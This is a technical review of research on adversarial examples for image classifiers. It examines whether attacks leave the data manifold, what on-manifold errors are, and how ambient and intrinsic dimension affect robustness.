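We can also use these numbers to compare how sensitive a network is to a typical single direction of each kind, by dividing the squared length of each part of the gradient by its number of dimensions and taking the square root. A normal direction has about 1.15 times the effect of a tangent direction on CIFAR-10, 0.85 times on ImageNet and 0.5 times on MNIST. These results fit a network that is equally sensitive to both kinds of direction better than one that is more sensitive to normal ones. Attacks go almost entirely off the manifold mainly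 because there are so many more normal directions.

"Indifferent" here refers only to the split between tangent and normal directions. The gradient can still have a lot of structure, and attacks would not transfer between networks if it had none. The small tangential part of a perturbation also often makes visual sense. When Shamir and colleagues perturbed an 8 so that the network would classify it as a 2, the tangential part darkened segments of the 8's two loops, as if opening them.

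Linearity is only an approximation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the boundary deviates slightly from linear at the scale of standard attacks, though for a classifier protected by a diffusion model. The tangent-only attacks also travel much farther than ordinary ones, about 1.9 instead of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, so the boundary can curve more over that distance.

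The strongest evidence against indifference is Fawzi and colleagues' comparison of on-manifold and unrestricted distances. For their generator, with k = 100, an indifferent network would give a ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted distance of √(3,072/100), or about 5.5. Their SVHN ratios fall on both sides of 5.5, but the ratios for the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were 21 and 30. Searching through a generator is difficult, so the attack can miss closer errors and overstate the on-manifold distance, which may partly explain the high CIFAR-10 ratios. It is not clear that this could make them four or five times the value expected under indifference, and the disagreement with Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result remains unresolved.

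### How good are the estimated tangent spaces?

All of Shamir and colleagues' measurements depend on the autoencoder. On average, a CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 from its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of an adversarial perturbation. For ImageNet the average was 38.8, compared with perturbations of about 0.15. The tangent space is therefore taken at the reconstruction, which is much farther from the original image than the adversarial example is.

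The reported errors are also inconsistent. Shamir and colleagues give a mean squared error of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would put the reconstruction at most about 0.55 from the original, which is still nearly twice the length of the perturbation.

Errors in the estimated tangent space can make a network look equally sensitive to directions along and off the manifold when it is not. If the estimate had nothing to do with the real tangent space, it would be an arbitrary k-dimensional subspace, and the ratio for attacks would be about √(n/k) regardless of the network. The tangential parts are meaningful, so the estimates contain some real information, but how much is unclear.

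Measurements at points where the tangent space is known are therefore useful. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a face classifier, using images made by a generator. The generator's derivatives give the exact tangent space of its own manifold at each image, so there is no reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues divided the length of the tangential part of the classifier's loss gradient by the length of the whole gradient, which is the reciprocal of Shamir and colleagues' ratio. For ordinarily trained classifiers, the results were only slightly above the random value of √(k/n) with both a low-resolution and a high-resolution generator, so the gradients were slightly more tangential than random directions would be.

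This supports indifference, but a generator's manifold only approximates that of real faces, and a gradient describes only the start of an attack's path to an error. The second limitation might also explain some of the conflict with Fawzi and colleagues, who measured distances.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) avoided the imbalance between tangent and normal directions by giving the attacker the same number of each. For every class in CIFAR-10, they ranked the 3,072 directions by how much the training images vary along them, then restricted attacks to either the top 500 or the bottom 500. An ordinary network kept 12% accuracy under attacks in the top directions, 22% under attacks in the bottom ones, and about 5% under an unrestricted attack.

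Attacks in the bottom directions did less damage, whereas they would have done more if the network had been steepest where the data vary least. But the bottom directions may not represent all normal directions. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, so many of the roughly 2,000 directions in the middle of the ranking, which this comparison leaves out, could also be nearly normal to the manifold.

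### Diffusion models as a measuring tool

Diffusion models offer another way to estimate distance and direction. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and in doing so it learns the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) shows that when the clean data lie in a flat subspace, the score splits into two perpendicular parts. One part points along the subspace towards more probable images. The other points straight back to the subspace, and its length is the distance from the subspace divided by a quantity h that depends on the noise level.

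Any displacement off the manifold should therefore lengthen the score. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that the score is longer for adversarial images than for clean ones and grows with the strength of the attack. The paper uses the score's length to measure how close an image is to the natural distribution. But in Shamir and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, the part perpendicular to the manifold is about 98.4% of the length of an attack and about 97.9% of the length of random noise, so the score should be almost equally long for both. A longer score is good evidence that an image has left the manifold, but it is little help in determining whether attacks leave the manifold more than random noise does.

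The score can also reveal the tangent space. Moving a distance t along a normal direction changes the score by t/h, which is large when there is little noise, while moving along the manifold changes it much less. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses this difference to separate normal from tangent directions, and reports that it does so accurately enough to project off-manifold perturbations back onto the manifold. *GeoEdit* (2026) estimates the tangent space without derivatives. It slightly varies the noise from which a diffusion model generates an image, then takes the main directions in which the resulting images differ as the tangent directions. Repeating Shamir and colleagues' measurements with tangent spaces like these would be a much better test than using reconstructions 7.88 away.

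### How robust training changes the gradient

Networks trained to be robust respond differently to noise along the manifold than to noise perpendicular to it. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) applied increasing amounts of robust training to CIFAR-10 networks. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space with an autoencoder, added random noise of a fixed length either along it or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed. If a network's sensitivity doesn't depend on the manifold, the two kinds of noise should have the same effect on average. The ordinary networks responded slightly more to perpendicular noise, which agrees with the factor of 1.15 from Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures.

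As robust training became stronger, the networks' sensitivity to noise perpendicular to the manifold fell steadily, while their sensitivity to noise along it hardly changed. Sensitivity along the manifold fell only when robust training was very strong, and accuracy then dropped sharply. This pattern held for adversarial training, training on noisy images and a direct penalty on gradient size.

The gradient penalty shows why this might happen. The penalty is proportional to |g|², the sum of the squared tangential and normal parts. A network has to respond to changes along the manifold to tell one class from another, so reducing the tangential part makes it less accurate. Reducing the normal part doesn't lower accuracy on clean data that lie exactly on the manifold. The penalty therefore removes the normal part first, even though it weights all directions equally. Srinivas and colleagues say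 they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way. The argument also assumes that normal directions carry no useful information, which the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

The gradient's direction changes substantially only if sensitivity in the normal directions drops substantially. When both kinds of noise have the same effect, 96% of the gradient's squared length is still normal, because 2,944 of the 3,072 directions are. For half of it to be tangential, each normal direction's effect would have to fall to about a fifth of each tangent direction's.

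Suppose robust training goes further and reduces the normal part of the gradient tenfold, starting from the 5.59 ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted distance that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The normal part falls from 5.5 times the tangential part to 0.55 times, and the angle between the shortest attack and the manifold falls from 80° to 29°. The shortest attack becomes almost five times as long, while the length of a tangent-only attack stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements show a similar pattern, with a ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted distance of only 4 for their adversarially trained network, below the 5.5 expected from an indifferent network.

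This fits the dimpled manifold model's account of why perturbations against robust networks often look like the target class. Srinivas and colleagues tested the resemblance by comparing the networks' gradients with a diffusion model's score, which they used as a stand-in for the gradient of the best possible classifier. The similarity rose as robust training became stronger, peaked while the networks were still accurate, and then declined.

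*TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) directly targets sensitivity in directions normal to the manifold. During training, it penalises variation in how strongly the network responds to a small step along the score, which is roughly normal to the manifold if density changes fastest in normal directions. Kozyra and Reinert report better performance under distribution shift in several settings. But the score gives only one direction at each image, so the penalty acts on other normal directions only to the extent that the score points differently at other images.

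## Are there genuine errors on the manifold of real data?

In one sense there are, because networks misclassify some unaltered photographs, and a real photograph is on the data manifold by definition. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give the example of a network that has learned to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them and so may misclassify a shark lying on sand. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can start from a correctly classified image and reach a nearby error without leaving the manifold.

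### What counts as a valid example

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as a changed image x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

where f is the network and p is the true data distribution. The changed image must be one that the data source could produce, the network must misclassify it, and y must still be its most probable class. Each of these conditions can fail.

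Researchers looking for errors on the manifold have to search a learned approximation of it, so the images they find can lie off the true manifold. For example, a generator that Stutz and colleagues trained on letters produced an irregular "A" that, strictly speaking, isn't on the true manifold.

The network's error is easy to observe, but it counts as a successful attack only if the network classified the original image correctly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the original image to have exactly one correct label and the network to predict it. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged, or by moving the prediction from one correct label to another. An attacker who uses a generator first encodes the image and decodes it again, and the network may misclassify the decoded copy before the attack begins.

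An attack can also change the true class. If an attacker closes the lower curve of a handwritten 5, it becomes a 6, and a network that classifies it as a 6 is correct.

The definition sets no limit on distance, so each study adds its own. Studies of on-manifold attacks usually limit how far the generator's input can move, and this limit has no fixed relation to one measured in pixels.

### Searching a learned manifold

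Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class of EMNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Each generator has an encoder that turns an image into a code of ten numbers and a decoder that turns a code back into an image.

1. Encode the image x to get its code z.
2. Search for a change ζ to the code that maximises the network's loss on the decoded image dec(z + ζ). No number in the code may change by more than 0.3, and each must stay between −2 and 2.
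3. Decode the changed code. The attack succeeds if the network misclassifies the result.

For their dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, they used the true generator, so the search stayed exactly on the manifold.

The attack found errors on every dataset, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use generators, attributes the same difficulty to the generator's low dimension and reconstruction errors. To address this, it adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph, which widens the search but no longer guarantees that the result is on the manifold. On a circle, for example, adding the difference between two points to a third usually gives a point off the circle.

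The changes that Stutz and colleagues found were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were usually larger in pixel terms than ordinary perturbations. The researchers also tried CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, where the network had to tell men from women. Most of the on-manifold examples there were not very realistic.

Using one generator per class is meant to preserve the label, since a decoder trained only on 7s should produce only 7s. Kindermans and Staats object that this assumes the classes lie on separate manifolds, although some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable. If the decoder for 7s produces something that most people would read as a 1, the method counts the answer "1" as an error, because it assumes without testing that the true class is unchanged.

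### Are they simply generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks at each size. The on-manifold attack succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was clear for the letters and EMNIST but weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where they thought the generated images weren't close enough to real test errors. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because the data source could have produced them as test images.

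If this is right, training on such examples should improve accuracy. It improved accuracy substantially on the letters, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was a poorer approximation. Replacing the generator with worst-case shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the benefit on both datasets.

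The conclusion classifies the errors correctly, but it doesn't explain why they are close to other images. Test error measures how common errors are, while the attack measures how many images have one nearby. A rough calculation, not in the paper, shows how far the two can differ. It assumes that the ten-number codes follow a standard normal distribution and that the network is wrong on 1% of them. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, an attack that can change each number by up to 0.3 can then reach an error from at least 1.1% of the correctly classified codes. If the errors lie beyond a flat diagonal boundary, so that changing all ten numbers helps, the share is 7.5%. If they are scattered in many small patches, it can be far higher. On the high-dimensional spheres, a network with no errors in 20 million test points still had errors close to typical points.

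So a low test error doesn't guarantee a low success rate for on-manifold attacks, although the two fell together in the networks and datasets tested.

The success rate of ordinary attacks, by contrast, hardly changed with test error as the training set grew, except for adversarially trained networks. This counts against the view that ordinary adversarial examples exist because errors on the manifold lie close to most images, since making those errors rarer should then have made the attacks succeed less often. The success rate may have had little room to change, because attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 succeed so often, but Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbation on CelebA and reached the same conclusion.

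The result doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because more data of the same kind would neither remove weights left over from initialisation nor stop a network from using predictive patterns that people can't see.

### Do on-manifold attacks succeed more often?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. They approximated the manifold in two ways.

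The first was a generator that takes the class label as an input. The table shows the networks' accuracy under projected gradient descent on the pixels and under the same method applied to the generator's latent code.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
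| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 50.9% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

For ordinary networks, the generator attack did more damage than the pixel attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but less on MNIST and ImageNet. These comparisons mean little because the two attacks' budgets have no common scale. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, and the generator attack could change the code by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the code budgets by looking at the quality of the generated images, and they acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals.

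Some of the errors on CIFAR-10 may be errors on blurred images, which are not on the manifold of sharp photographs. They used a variational autoencoder for this dataset, and they report that even a small change to the code blurred the image. Their theory shows why some detail is lost before any attack. They analyse a linear generator that treats part of the data's variation as noise with variance σ². If the data have variance λ in a direction that the code represents, the decoded copies have variance (λ − σ²)²/λ in that direction. When λ is twice σ², this is only a quarter of the original variance. The copies don't vary at all in directions that the code doesn't represent.

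Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 5.4% to 50.2%, but under the generator attack only from 3.4% to 8.5%. Training on generated examples instead gave 26.7% accuracy under the generator attack and 3.2% under the pixel attack. Training against either attack gave hardly any protection against the other, which suggests that the two exploit largely different weaknesses. On MNIST, a network trained on both kinds of example kept about 96% accuracy under each attack.

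Xiao and colleagues explain this with a model in which the data are normally distributed and lie in a flat subspace. The loss in this model divides each squared displacement by the data's variance in that direction. The data have no variance perpendicular to the subspace, so an unrestricted attack can raise the loss without limit by moving in those directions. Adversarial training then concentrates on these directions and neglects the ones along the manifold.

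Their second approximation uses no generator, only the high-variance directions that they compared with low-variance ones. Both attacks in that comparison have the same L2 budget, and a small perturbation is unlikely to change the true class. But a flat set of directions only crudely approximates a curved manifold, so the data source might not be able to produce the resulting image.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that high-variance directions were more dangerous than low-variance ones for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, as they were for the ordinary one, but their numbers are hard to interpret. The network's accuracy was 58.74% when attacks used 1,000 directions of one kind and 66.43% when they used 1,000 of the other. In the text, they assign the lower figure to the low-variance directions, which contradicts their conclusion and is presumably a slip. They also report 73.22% accuracy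 under an unrestricted attack. At the same budget, an attack that can use all 3,072 directions should lower accuracy at least as much as one limited to 1,000, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted search missed many errors.

### A dataset with known labels

Kindermans and Staats avoided both the imperfect generator and the uncertain label by creating their own data. Each 60 × 60 image shows a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of numbers into 100 points on the curve, and a program determines the correct label from those points. An attacker can therefore search the exact manifold, and the researchers can recompute the correct label after every change.

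They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million images without repeating any, and it classified 98.75% of test images correctly. They then attacked it while staying on the manifold, by changing the numbers that generate the curve, using nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging budget, 0.075, reduced accuracy to 94.8%. An attack on the pixels, which was not confined to the manifold, reduced accuracy to 12.86% with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see.

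This comparison doesn't depend on matching a code budget to a pixel budget, because no code budget in that range lowered accuracy further. But the 94.8% is only an upper bound on robustness to on-manifold attacks. Accuracy rose again at larger budgets, which could not happen with a perfect search, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The attack searched for inputs that the network would not give the original label, so with a large budget it often changed the true class as well, or produced a curve that was easier to classify. A search that had to keep the true class might find more errors.

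Kindermans and Staats also measured how far each image was from the true boundary between the classes. They moved each image along the manifold until its correct label changed, choosing the direction with a network trained on a different family of curves so that the measurement would not repeat the first network's mistakes. About 6% of all test images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images the network got wrong. On-manifold adversarial errors were also closer to the boundary than typical images, though farther than ordinary test errors. Many of these adversarial errors looked ambiguous even to a person, so the researchers call them excusable. Errors under the pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than typical images, and many were obvious mistakes.

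To test the off-manifold explanation further, they trained a network on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 stayed well inside the region covered by the training data. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary. But noise training also changes how the network responds to fine patterns, so this result alone doesn't show that leaving the manifold caused the original errors.

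The experiment also supports the link Stutz and colleagues drew between on-manifold errors and test error. With 120 × 120 images, the network misclassified 0.41% of clean images and 1.38% under the worst on-manifold attack. With the smaller images, those rates were 1.25% and 5.2%. The attack therefore multiplied the error rate by roughly three for the larger images and four for the smaller ones.

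Real image datasets are much less favourable. Accuracy on the curves was 97.95% with about two million training images, nearly twice as many as ImageNet has, and 89.35% with about 33,000. Photographs are also more varied than curves, and many have more than one reasonable label. Networks trained on photographs probably make more on-manifold errors, and some of these may be far from any true boundary, as a few were on the curves.

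### Diffusion models as the manifold

Diffusion models generate far more realistic images than the generators in these earlier studies, so recent attacks use them to approximate the manifold. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the usual method. The attacker runs the denoising process backwards to find a noisy code from which the model would regenerate the photograph, adjusts that code to increase the classifier's loss, and then denoises it.

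A picture generated with a diffusion model may still lie off the manifold, because the denoising pulls it towards natural images while the attack pulls it towards an error. Collins and colleagues argue that the result is often an ordinary adversarial example just beside the manifold. They generated pictures with and without the classifier's influence, and the difference between them was a small perturbation like those from pixel attacks.

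Their own method, NatADiff, weakens such perturbations by averaging the classifier's response over transformed copies of the picture. It also guides the diffusion model with a prompt that names the true class and the wrong one, such as "banana and burger". Pictures made using a ResNet-50 fooled nine networks 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for a standard pixel attack. But the method works by adding features of the wrong class. If a picture of a burger also contains something like a banana, "banana" may be a reasonable answer.

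Collins and colleagues assessed naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The adversarial images scored 51.4 against ImageNet's validation photographs, while the unaltered photographs in the same comparison scored 58.0, so a low FID is weak evidence that an individual image looks natural.

Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate real and adversarial images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The adversarial images came from three diffusion attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 50 participants for each attack. One of the attacks, ACA, explicitly searches a low-dimensional manifold within the diffusion model.

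| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, adversarial images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

The researchers had counted differences of up to 0.2 as imperceptible, but even the smallest difference was 1.1. ACA's pictures only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object abstractly. Automated measures ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order to people. For example, people rated a recolouring attack worst of the six attacks in the study, at −1.69, but it scored best on a measure closely related to FID.

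These ratings are strong evidence that the pictures were not natural, but they don't show whether people would have kept the original label, because participants judged only whether an image looked modified. The choice of network may also have made the attacks look less natural, since fooling a robust network usually takes larger changes. An ordinary network might have nearby errors that look more natural.

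Later attacks leave both questions open. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, adjust the diffusion model's code using only the class probabilities that the target network returns. This reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet networks to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. A stronger version guides the picture towards the network's second choice of class, which they warn can introduce features of that class. They therefore offer an alternative that slightly changes the prompt's internal representation and preserves image quality better.

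Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, explicitly check that images look natural and keep their label, but they use a language model instead of people. Their attack uses an image editor to make realistic changes to the background, weather, or colours and materials. The language model then rejects results that look implausible or alter the main object. The attack succeeded more often than four earlier ones on all eight networks they tested. Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest caution about such checks, since GPT-4o, an older model, gave only 29% of the AdvPP images a negative rating. Even if every edited picture is natural and keeps its label, a new background is a large change, so the attack would show that networks make errors on plausible photographs, as the shark on sand does, but not that those errors lie close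 to the original image.

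## Which dimension makes a classifier vulnerable?

Researchers can change the ambient and intrinsic dimensions separately in artificial data, which is rarely possible with photographs. The competing explanations of adversarial examples lead to different predictions about the effects of these changes. Adding coordinates that never vary raises the ambient dimension, n, without otherwise changing the data. Giving the data new ways to vary within the same space raises the intrinsic dimension, k, and so lowers the codimension, n − k.

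| Explanation | n rises, data unchanged | k rises, n unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes add up (the linear argument) | More vulnerable | No direct effect |
| Networks are fragile in normal directions | More vulnerable | Slightly less vulnerable |
| Errors on the manifold lie close to most points | No change | More vulnerable |
| Networks use predictive patterns that people can't see | More vulnerable only if the new coordinates carry such patterns | Depends on what the new variation reveals about the class |

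The table omits the dimension of a network's class regions because that dimension results from training, so an experimenter can't set it by choosing the data.

### The linear argument and its correction

The linear argument concerns only n, since changing every value by ε can shift a linear classifier's score by ε times n times the average absolute weight. If a classifier of MNIST images, with n = 784, has an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε is 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, enough to reduce confidence in the right answer from 99.9% to 5%. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a real linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and with the same ε they raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

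*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that weights get smaller as the number of inputs, n, grows. Networks normally start with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. The average size of a weight therefore falls as 1/√n, so the shift grows as √n, rather than in proportion to n as it would if the weights stayed the same size. Going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 values to ImageNet's 150,528 multiplies n by 49 but the shift by only 7.

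Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in newly initialised ReLU networks of many designs. To a first approximation, an attack with an L-infinity budget of ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which grows as √n. An L2 attack raises the loss by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't depend on n. Vulnerability to L2 attacks therefore grows with image size only if the budget does too, as it does when the attacker can change each pixel by the same amount at every image size.

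To test whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. With adversarial training, the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was essentially the same at every size.

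A simple linear model suggests that the extra fragility comes from random differences between weights that training leaves in place. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel has become 64 identical copies. Clean images never contain differences between these copies, so such differences are perpendicular to the data manifold. Gradient descent changes the weights of all 64 copies by the same amount, so the differences between those weights keep their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them. A classifier that averaged the copies would be no more fragile than one for the small images. In this experiment, the linear argument and the leftover-weights account describe the same weakness. The leftover-weights account would also explain why Tanay and Griffin found no extra fragility when they enlarged MNIST images for a linear classifier, if their training method gave the copies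 equal weights.

Extra pixels can help, however, if they carry real detail and the network learns to use it robustly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels per side and shrank them. Vulnerability again increased with image size, but adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

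*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption that networks are close to linear around an image. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the paper found that a clean image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. A straight line in the attack direction also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which seems too strong because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly across many training methods, so the first-order effect appears to be large even if it doesn't explain everything.

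### Pixel count and image complexity

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that a classifier need not become more vulnerable when images are enlarged by copying pixels. Suppose each pixel of an MNIST image becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging turns any perturbation with L2 norm bε into one with norm at most ε. The large image's norm is also b times that of the small one, so the best achievable robustness relative to the image's norm stays the same.

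Shafahi and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training became far more vulnerable as the images grew. With adversarial training, doubling the number of pixels per side doubled the L2 perturbation that the networks could withstand, as the theorem predicts. Since the same data allow a more robust classifier, the added vulnerability comes from the training method. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results.

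Their more general theorem gives a limit that no classifier can escape. It applies to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and to any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of this cube. The share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer is at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest probability density of the class, and U = 1 for images spread evenly over the cube. In that case, 99.97% of images are within a distance of 1 of a different answer, although the cube's diagonal has length √n, or 55 for CIFAR-10.

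The formula doesn't contain n, but U can grow very quickly with n. If a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, U would be at least 2^3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the diagonal. Real images are much more concentrated than that, so the theorem places hardly any practical limit on them. When pixels are copied and ε grows to match, U rises just enough to cancel the effect of the larger ε.

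Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets with nearly the same ambient dimension. MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10, whose images seem to lie near manifolds of higher dimension.

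The comparison shows that pixel count can't explain the difference between these datasets, but it doesn't isolate intrinsic dimension, because photographs of cats and dogs also differ from handwritten digits in contrast, background and how far apart the classes are. Whether CIFAR-10 even has the higher intrinsic dimension depends on the method used to estimate it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports estimates of 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10 based on distances between neighbouring images, but 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10 based on the number of main directions in which neighbouring images vary.

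### Intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours

*The vulnerability of learning to adversarial perturbation increases with intrinsic dimensionality* (Amsaleg et al., 2017) gives a theoretical reason to expect intrinsic dimension to affect a classifier's vulnerability. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality, ℓ, which takes the neighbour-counting rule from Pope and colleagues and applies it to a single point. The number of neighbours within a radius r of that point grows as r to the power ℓ.

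When ℓ is high, a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. The distance to the j-th nearest neighbour is proportional to j^(1/ℓ), so the hundredth is ten times as far away as the nearest when ℓ is 2, but only 1.26 times as far when ℓ is 20. Suppose an attacker moves the point straight towards its hundredth neighbour until that neighbour is as close as the nearest one was. The move covers a fraction 1 − 100^(−1/ℓ) of the original distance to that neighbour, which is 90% for ℓ = 2, 21% for ℓ = 20 and 4.5% for ℓ = 100.

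A classifier that labels each point by its nearest neighbours should therefore be easier to attack when ℓ is high. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, reports that a small perturbation can then arbitrarily change the rank of a point's nearest neighbour. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) studies the related problem of finding the items most similar to a query. It concludes that as ℓ rises, a given change of rank requires a smaller relative perturbation, and the size required varies less from case to case.

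This prediction is the opposite of the off-manifold view's, but "small" here means small compared with the distance between data points. With ℓ = 26, the highest estimate that Pope and colleagues gave for CIFAR-10, the attacker in the example has to cover 16% of the distance to the hundredth neighbour. A perturbation of 0.3, about the size that fools an ordinary network, would be enough only if that neighbour were less than 2 away, and different CIFAR-10 photographs are generally much farther apart. The argument also concerns rankings of neighbours, so it doesn't directly show where a neural network's decision boundary lies.

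### The gap between the two dimensions

Haldar and colleagues argue that the gap, n − k, is the root cause of imperceptible attacks. In their model, the data form clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Points within a cluster vary in k directions, apart from a little noise. Each cluster has its own random offset, typically of size τ in each of the n coordinates. A two-layer ReLU network trains on these data until it converges.

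They proved that the network classifies typical new points correctly with high probability, but that small perturbations in the n − k off-manifold directions can still fool it. For a fixed number of clusters, the L2 length needed is at most proportional to

k / (τ√(n − k))

and the largest change needed to any coordinate is at most proportional to

k√(log(n − k)) / (τ(n − k)).

In the model, τ must shrink as n grows so that the offset's total length, about τ√n, stays bounded. If that length is constant, the L2 limit levels off as n grows, while the L-infinity limit keeps falling towards zero. Most of this fall occurs because a perturbation of fixed L2 length changes each coordinate less when it is spread over more coordinates. This is also why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grows with √n.

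The offsets distinguish this theory from that of Melamed and colleagues, whose data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Haldar and colleagues point out that with such data, the leftover weights become negligible compared with the useful ones if training continues long enough. In their own model, the fragility persists because the offsets extend off the manifold and affect the weights there. In simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust.

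However, the offsets also help to predict the class, because every point in a cluster has the same offset, in both the training data and new data. The attack in the proof moves an input against the combined offsets of its own class and towards those of the other class. Haldar and colleagues call this an off-manifold attack, but the offsets also fit Ilyas and colleagues' description of useful non-robust features. The theorem supports both views, so it can't be used to choose between them.

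In their first set of simulations, Haldar and colleagues kept k at 100 and increased n. The attack strength needed to reduce accuracy to 10% changed as the theory predicted. The share of an unrestricted attack that lay along the manifold fell as n rose. They interpret this as growing vulnerability to off-manifold perturbations, but the expected share for random noise, k/n, also falls as n rises.

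They also added a grey border to MNIST images, which does not change the distances between images. A border three pixels wide raises n from 784 to 1,156. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network shrank, then levelled off. The border contains no information about the digit, so a network could ignore it and lose nothing. This is good evidence that useless coordinates make ordinarily trained networks more fragile, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found when they added constant coordinates to circles.

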